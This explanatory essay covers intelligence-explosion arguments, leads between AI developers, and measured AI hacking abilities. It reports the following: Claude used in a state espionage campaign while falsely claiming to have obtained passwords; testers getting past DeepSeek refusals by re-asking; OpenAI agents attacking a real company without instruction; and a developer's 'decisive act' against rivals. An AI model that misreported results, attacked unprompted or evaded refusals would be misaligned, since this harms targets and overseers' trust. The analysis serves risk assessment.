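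The conclusion is sensitive to the first part of the calculation. Estimates of how fast software efficiency improves range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the same formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% a point, which the 9% would exceed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than the paper assumes, each unit of effort has been producing less, and the threshold is higher.

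The return per point may also have risen. In Anthropic's informal polls, staff reported that a newer internal model gave them twice the gain they had reported from Mythos 5. If the newer model is five points ahead, or about four months of progress at the industry's recent pace, a doubling works out to 15% per point. That would put the staff's estimates close to the threshold, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

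The three papers disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because they ask different questions. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation, Tadepalli asks where recent trends in automation would lead, and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself. An explosion could be possible later even though the loop is too weak today. All three papers call for better data, but Chan and colleagues say much of it is available only inside the companies. For example, nobody outside knows how much the companies spend on running AI researchers.

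### The dispute over computing power

The disagreement about computing power concerns experiments, because a company with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips as before might generate far more ideas than it could test. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out how well research labour can replace computing power by looking at how companies responded to changes in their relative price. Cunningham and colleagues call the pair's findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

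Experiments may not have to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions. But a small experiment may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, and Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

A related worry is that better software may only help with bigger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that improvements in the main stage of training multiplied efficiency by about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the software and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

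Computing power also accounts for a large part of present progress. By the figures in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, tripling efficiency each year adds about seven points a year to the index, and increasing training compute four- to fivefold each year adds nine or ten. If companies stopped adding chips, AI would have to make software improve more than twice as fast to keep up the present pace.

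However, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more. While this growth continues, a loop too weak to sustain itself on fixed hardware could still speed up progress. METR saw no clear sign that Anthropic would face a serious shortage over the next 12 months. In practice, then, a leading company doesn't need a loop that passes the strict test of being self-sustaining.

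### Bottlenecks elsewhere and the length of each round

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part AI has not improved holds it back.

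They also distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* ones, which matter to the wider economy. Because AI improves fastest at tasks that a computer can check, a self-sustaining loop could produce programs that are extraordinarily good at designing algorithms, without a matching improvement in biology or manufacturing. A developer planning a decisive act would need to know which abilities had improved, since a large lead in programming might not extend to operations in the physical world.

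Ord, an Oxford philosopher, focuses on the *generation time*, the time one round of the loop takes. In simple growth equations, which treat improvement as continuous, capability reaches infinity in less than eight years if a = 1.2 and the first doubling takes one year. Real improvements come in steps. Ord proves that finite improvements, however large, can take capability to infinity by a fixed date only if the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is very unlikely. Large training runs, for example, can take three months or more.

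Progress can be much faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Ord's example is a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern lasted a year, capability would grow about 300-fold. He considers it plausible that automation would shorten each round of improvement to some minimum length, after which progress would continue at a high but steady rate and finally level off near some limit. For a rival, it matters most how far the leader gets before levelling off.

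Ord's argument also weakens every attempt to predict an explosion from past data. Except in the simplest equations, an explosion depends on returns at levels of capability that nobody has reached, so returns measured over a limited period can't show whether one will occur. Some measures could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An infinite time horizon on METR's test, for example, would only mean that AI never failed at tasks of that kind.

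### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

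Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed. They also said that firm believers often leave academia to join the companies, while sceptics noted that the companies have investors to impress. Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

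The sample can't show what researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through research on self-improving AI or through personal contacts, and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews also took place before AI agents were writing most of the code at companies such as Anthropic.

Forecasters have been more cautious than the people interviewed. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about automation, which could happen without that acceleration in effective compute.

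### What a self-sustaining loop would do to a lead

A working loop could make the lead premise true through many small improvements, without any sudden jump. Suppose software efficiency triples each year and the leader is three months ahead. Its software is then about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's. If the leader's pace rises tenfold, it makes two and a half years of progress at the old rate in three months. Its software is then about 16 times as efficient as that of a rival still three months behind on the same path. Ord expects the loop to make winner-take-all outcomes more likely for this reason, and Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace.

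This result depends on the rival having a similar amount of computing power, because the growth rate in the simple model depends on the number of chips as well as on software. At a = 1.2, software that is 1.3 times as capable raises the leader's growth rate by only about 5%. If the growth rate is proportional to computing power, a rival with slightly more than 5% more computing power would improve faster than the leader and eventually overtake it. The further a exceeds b, the harder it is for extra chips to make up for a late start.

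The leader would also have to keep its methods and best models to itself. Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. In the paper's detailed breakdown, however, 20 gave a clear view on public release, and only half of those expected companies to keep the systems internal. They usually argued that selling the models would help competitors and use up scarce chips. Others expected companies to release them because they need revenue, and a few doubted that anyone could keep the methods secret while staff change jobs and foreign governments spy.

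Secrecy would help the leader keep its advantage, but rivals would not know how large that advantage was. Chan and colleagues fear that a rival state might then threaten or attack the leader first, a concern also raised in the Astral Codex Ten commentary. The danger would be greatest early in the acceleration, when the leader's AI might not yet be strong enough to protect the leader.

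## Whether one developer pulls away from the others

A developer can carry out a decisive act only while its AI is far stronger than everyone else's. Evidence that rivals catch up quickly therefore supports the spread premise but weakens the lead premise. If they do, many developers will soon have dangerous AI and stopping them looks more urgent, but the leader has less time to act and a smaller advantage.

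### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and half of them stayed at the top for about seven weeks or less. OpenAI's o1 stayed the longest of these, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but Epoch AI counted models rather than companies, and a company's new model often overtakes its own earlier one. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in first place, so the company led for 194 days in a row. By the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI also held first place from June 2025 until the data end a year later, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

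OpenAI's lead was usually small. In December 2025 its GPT-5.2 Pro scored 1.3 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, which is about five weeks of progress at 14 points a year. In June 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone is 158 to 170, so these scores don't show which model was better. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

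Other indexes sometimes rank a different developer first. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models on its own tests, put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and ranked Meta third among developers.

### How soon rivals reach the same level

Yudkowsky predicted in 2022 that five other developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. We can't test that directly, but we can measure how long five developers took to reach an ordinary milestone after the first did. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150 on the ECI, on 7 August 2025. The table lists the first model from each other developer to exceed that score, using Epoch AI's data.

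| Developer | Model | ECI score | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 6.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | 8.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 8.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 9.4 |

The fifth rival needed a little over eight months, about a third of the time Yudkowsky allowed. Three of the six are Chinese companies, and anyone can download Moonshot's model. Rivals also caught up faster than they did with GPT-4, which no rival passed for almost a year. For ordinary abilities, the spread premise has held up better than Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, expected. This creates a difficulty for the rest of his argument, because a leader with eight months has much less time to act than one with two years.

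The comparison has limits. Followers learn from what leaders publish and sell, so they might learn much less from a company that kept a dangerous system to itself. Reaching the dangerous level could also take more computing power than most of these companies can afford.

Open-weight models matter most for the spread premise, because their developers can't control who uses them. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no available model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the widely quoted figure of four months is a low estimate of the lag.

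The gap has not closed over time. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The lag varies a lot between models. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of the WeirdML programming test, Meta's Llama 3 took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although it did not fully catch up.

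The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index after 3.4 months. On the ECI, the same model still scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was then seven months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Most published lags are therefore probably too short.

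### The lag on cyber tasks

The lag in dangerous skills could be larger or smaller than the lag on a general index. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag for computer attacks was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

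The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because there are far fewer networks than short tasks.

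Open models may not keep up at this rate. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will match them. The next strong open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did not match them in tests by AISI and its American counterpart. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain the shortfall.

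Another part of the spread premise is that some developers will be careless with dangerous AI, and these tests support it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The models are also cheap to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

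AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which fits the process view. A company planning a decisive act would have to carry it out in those same months, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. After that, the company would have to find every copy, or every computer able to run one, instead of disabling a few rival laboratories.

### What a lag of four months is worth

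The leader's advantage depends on how much AI improves over the time that a rival is behind. Suppose the leading system can do 40-hour tasks and a rival is four months behind. The rival's system can do 20-hour tasks if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, but only 10-hour tasks if it doubles every two months.

The lag in months can therefore shrink while the leader's advantage grows. Suppose the lag falls from eight months to five and a half while the doubling time for task length falls from six months to four. The leader could complete tasks 2.5 times as long as the rival's before the change, and 2.6 times as long after it.

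Suppose a decisive act needed a 64-fold advantage, which is six doublings. A developer with a four-month lead would need a doubling time of 20 days to gain that advantage, and one with a seven-week lead would need about eight days. The measured doubling time in 2026 was about four months, which would give a developer with a four-month lead about a twofold advantage. Nobody knows what advantage the act would require, so 64 is only an illustration, but twofold seems far too little to disable companies that have similar AI and the protection of their governments.

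### Systems outsiders can't see

All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released or have not let enough people test. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their best systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For instance, its table lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no score.

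METR's staff saw some of Anthropic's unreleased models during their assessment. According to The Indian Express, three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic also had an unreleased model as early as 2022. If a company finishes training a model three months before releasing it, a competitor four months behind the public release is seven months behind the company itself.

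That adds most to the lag of companies that publish their models promptly. It adds much less to the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI if both hold models back for about the same time. Limited information can also make a developer appear to lead when it doesn't. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was five points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, or about four months of progress. But Anthropic had a stronger system, Mythos Preview, which had appeared earlier that month. Naam estimated its score at about 161, practically the same as GPT-5.5 Pro's.

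Computing power is another hidden advantage. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users can, and so get much more from the same model. He gives no source for the number. It also compares companies with the public, while a decisive act depends on the gap between companies. That gap could be much smaller, and there are no good public figures for it.

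Companies may also differ in how much their AI helps them build the next one. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, suggests that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. If this is right and the difference lasts, the lead will grow even if every company has the same number of chips. However, this is one person's judgement, and METR has examined only Anthropic in this depth.

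### What makes a lead last

Technological leads usually fade as others copy them. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asks when a lead in AGI would grow instead. He models two economic blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (*x*), in how widely they use it (*z*) and in how much AI hardware they have, and in some versions also in their other capital. When chips are plentiful, the hardware gap doesn't affect the other two, and once the leader's initial head start is over, *x* and *z* change at these rates:

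change in x = −p·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x − q·z

Here p and q are the rates at which copying and wider adoption close the gaps, β is how much the leader learns from using AI more, and ρ is how strongly improvements in AI encourage more use. If p and q are positive, the lead grows whenever β × ρ is larger than p × q. For example, if p and q are both 0.14 a year, each gap would halve in about five years on its own. But if β and ρ are both 0.2, the lead keeps growing, because β × ρ is 0.04 and p × q is only about 0.02. So a lead can become permanent even if AI never speeds up its own development.

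A shortage of chips slows this process at first, because the leader can't use its AI as widely as it wants. But the leader also earns more and can spend the money on chips, which lets it use its AI more and learn more from that use. The shortage can then keep the follower behind.

An intelligence explosion corresponds to a negative p, which means that a gap in quality causes itself to widen. Sytsma ran about 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, and in roughly half of them the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the leader then invested a tenth of its income in AI hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income each year. A 100-fold income gap was more common after a longer head start. With slow investment, it occurred in 39% of runs after a three-month head start and 58% after a two-year one. The blocs returned to equality in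 about 20% of runs, whatever the head start.

These percentages are weak evidence of how likely such dominance is, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew p evenly from a range in which five eighths of the values are negative, so about 2,500 of the runs assume an intelligence explosion. Of those, 1,942 reached the 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. Large permanent leads in this model therefore depend mostly on an intelligence explosion and are rare without one.

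We can't infer p from the lags measured so far either. A follower that stays four months behind copies old advances as fast as the leader makes new ones, but those two rates could both be fast or both be slow.

The dominance Sytsma describes also differs from what a decisive act requires. It is economic, and he says it doesn't imply an ability to coerce anyone. Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader needed ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and a follower with nuclear weapons would have most of that decade to threaten, bargain or attack. The model concerns whole economies, so a company would need its government's support to turn its own lead into this kind of dominance.

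Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest measure was to restrict the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand. A forceful version of this prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with an intelligence explosion, although starting earlier helped. He warns that a government that waits for definite evidence may be too late to respond.

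### Whether a large lead would appear only at the end

Someone who believes in a local takeoff can accept every figure about the close race without changing their mind. Companies hire from the same pool and buy similar chips, so they should stay close while people still do most of the research. On this view, the leader pulls away only when its AI does nearly all of the research, and then does so within months. Yudkowsky made a similar point with his comparison to the first nuclear reactor.

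The reply is coherent, and no evidence from 2026 refutes it. But if it is consistent with a close race right up to the last moment, then nothing observed so far supports the premise that one developer will pull away. A more useful version would predict that gaps between developers start to widen as AI takes over more of the research, which outsiders can partly check.

Anthropic is the best test case because, by its own measure, Claude led a rapidly growing share of the company's research during 2026. In November 2025, its newest model, Opus 4.5, was 3.8 points behind the best model on the ECI. In June 2026, Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind. This gain of about 3.5 points on the leader in six and a half months fits METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up, but the extra speed had gone into catching up. If Anthropic kept gaining at that rate for another year, it would be about six points ahead,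 or five months of progress at the industry's recent pace. Even that lead would be only a little more than a twofold advantage in task length.

A better test may come soon. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The case for a local takeoff will be much weaker if AI then leads most of the research at two or more companies and their best internal models remain within a few months and a few points of each other. It will be much stronger if one company's margin grows over several successive models and rivals take longer to match each new one.

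Public scores may not distinguish these outcomes, because the decisive gap could open between models that nobody outside the companies has seen. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the company has committed to hosting outside evaluators. They could determine whether one developer is pulling away only if other leading companies gave evaluators similar access and let them compare unreleased models across companies.

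## What AI can do in finding and exploiting software flaws

A developer with a large lead would still need a way to affect its rivals' property from a distance. Every AI project runs on computers, so the most obvious method is to break into them. The UK's AISI has tested AI systems for this ability since 2023, so the record is longer than for most dangerous skills.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

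A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets someone make a computer do things its owner doesn't allow, such as hand over private data. An *exploit* is a working way to take advantage of the mistake, and a *patch* is a change to the software that fixes it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about yet, so they couldn't have patched it.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch shows attackers where the mistake was. Many owners install patches late, and much of the real harm comes from attacks on computers whose owners have not yet installed an available patch. Defenders therefore have to write the patch before attackers find the flaw, and then install it before attackers can work backwards from it.

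### The first finds

In April 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested GPT-4 on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities, using undefended copies of the affected software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 with the published descriptions, but only one without them. This suggests it could exploit flaws that someone else had explained but could rarely find them itself.

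That November, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable zero-day in SQLite, a database program built into most phones. SQLite's developers had fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google called the results highly experimental and thought that a conventional testing tool set up for SQLite would probably have done at least as well.

Around the same time, the American defence research agency DARPA was running the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, the rules banned human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs so they would know the right answers. DARPA (2024) reported that in the August 2024 semifinal, competitors' systems found 22 planted flaws, patched 15, and also found one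 real flaw in SQLite.

The AI systems did much better in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge than in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal. They patched 43, or 68%, up from 25%, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted and wrote 11 patches for them. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 were for programs written in Java rather than C, an older language that much of the internet's basic software uses.

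DARPA's widely quoted cost of about $152 per task covers any scored success, even one that only showed a flaw exists. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. A single team would have needed less, because the teams often worked on the same flaws. Nobody attacked the software during the competition, and the patches didn't need approval from the programs' real developers.

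### AI in a real espionage campaign

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign that September and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per target.

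The attackers broke into only a few of their targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. The campaign mainly shows that AI could save a skilled group a lot of work. Unlike the tests, it involved real organisations with their own defences, but Anthropic is the only source for how much of the work AI did.

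RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (December 2026) lists other recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. It is unclear how much AI added to what the attackers could have done without it.

### How AISI measures progress

AISI's simplest tests are *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which a model must retrieve hidden text by exploiting a weakness in one system. The best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's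 cyber capabilities*.

AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, as METR does for programming, but focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 or 5.9 a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

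The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is weakest on long tasks, because only six take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. For most of the tasks in the set, AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long they take instead of timing people doing them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With this limit, the results understate what recent models can do, but without it the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

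A real attack combines many such steps across a network. AISI simulates one in The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at this network. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, provides better evidence. The earlier version never completed it, and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

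Both networks were easy targets in important ways. The models started with access, the networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but that the tests couldn't show whether it would succeed against good defences.

### What Mythos Preview found in real software

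Anthropic had meanwhile used the model to look for flaws in real programs. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, says the model found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. The developers had patched both before Anthropic described them.

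Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave early access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In October 2026 it opened its advanced cyber models to security professionals more widely, in three tiers of access. This is close to what Critch hoped for in 2022, since a company that had gained a surprising ability showed it to outsiders and let them use it for protection.

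The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the press repeated Anthropic's claims too readily. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic accepts that publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. But one comparison favours Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

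Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws is stronger than its claim about finding them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as a "step-change". They were most worried by the model's ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. A real operation also requires getting into a particular organisation and staying there while its staff try to remove the intruder, which finding flaws in code doesn't test.

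### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, include a "Critical" level for cyber ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February 2026. In August it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level.

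Astra first scored 100% on a public test of building exploits for known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. In sessions led by experts, it also built working attacks from unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

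OpenAI ran these assessments itself, on individual products rather than organisations with security staff. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That result can be consistent with OpenAI's finding, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and OpenAI's threshold doesn't require a model to defeat every defence.

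OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards, after agents running an earlier model had attacked a real company without being told to. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities and planned to extend access to defenders later.

### A harder network, solved at the first attempt

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger protection than The Last Ones. AISI built it over five months with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection on its machines and a separate workstation for administrators,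 and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The task was to get an administrator's scrambled password from the research part of the network.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Time and cost both fell by about 60% between the two models, which were released less than three months apart. The models formed hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, and AISI had not seen models do this kind of original experimental research during a test before.

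The simulated network had no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond, and no real users or cloud services. AISI had turned off one of the standard Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The network's software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. The result is therefore little evidence of how the models would have broken in from outside.

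AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter limits and that users must pass a separate check to use its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. AISI still regards the scores as a minimum because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human partner could raise them.

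The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or escape a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models to match those models during 2027.

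### A jump or a steepening trend

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. If that puts its 80% time horizon at about eight hours, the horizon had doubled almost five times in the seven months since Sonnet 4.5. At the usual rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, that would have taken 23 months, about 16 longer than it did. The 16-month figure is very rough, because six tasks are too few to establish a horizon and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend. On Epoch AI's general index, by contrast, Mythos Preview was less than two months ahead of the trend.

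OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks, so a lucky training run at one company is unlikely to explain the gains. In AISI figures reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%. AISI also concluded that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

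The network tests make the change look more sudden than it was, because a model finishes only if every step succeeds. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of completing each of 32 steps, so that its chance of finishing is *p* to the power 32. At 90% per step, it finishes about 3% of the time, and ten attempts would usually all fail. At 96.3% per step it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it finishes 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a moderate gain in reliability can turn repeated failure into frequent success. Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average before any model had completed the whole attack.

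The same caution applies to Zero Energy, on which the models went from no successes to 23 out of 23. Irregular tested skills separately and found uneven gains across the same change of model, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Average success rose from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, though scores that reach 100% may not show further gains. Irregular found the least progress in evading detection, where average success rose from 51% to 52%. AISI's tests did not measure that skill, because nobody was watching its networks for intruders.

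AISI revised its cyber forecasts upwards throughout 2026, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

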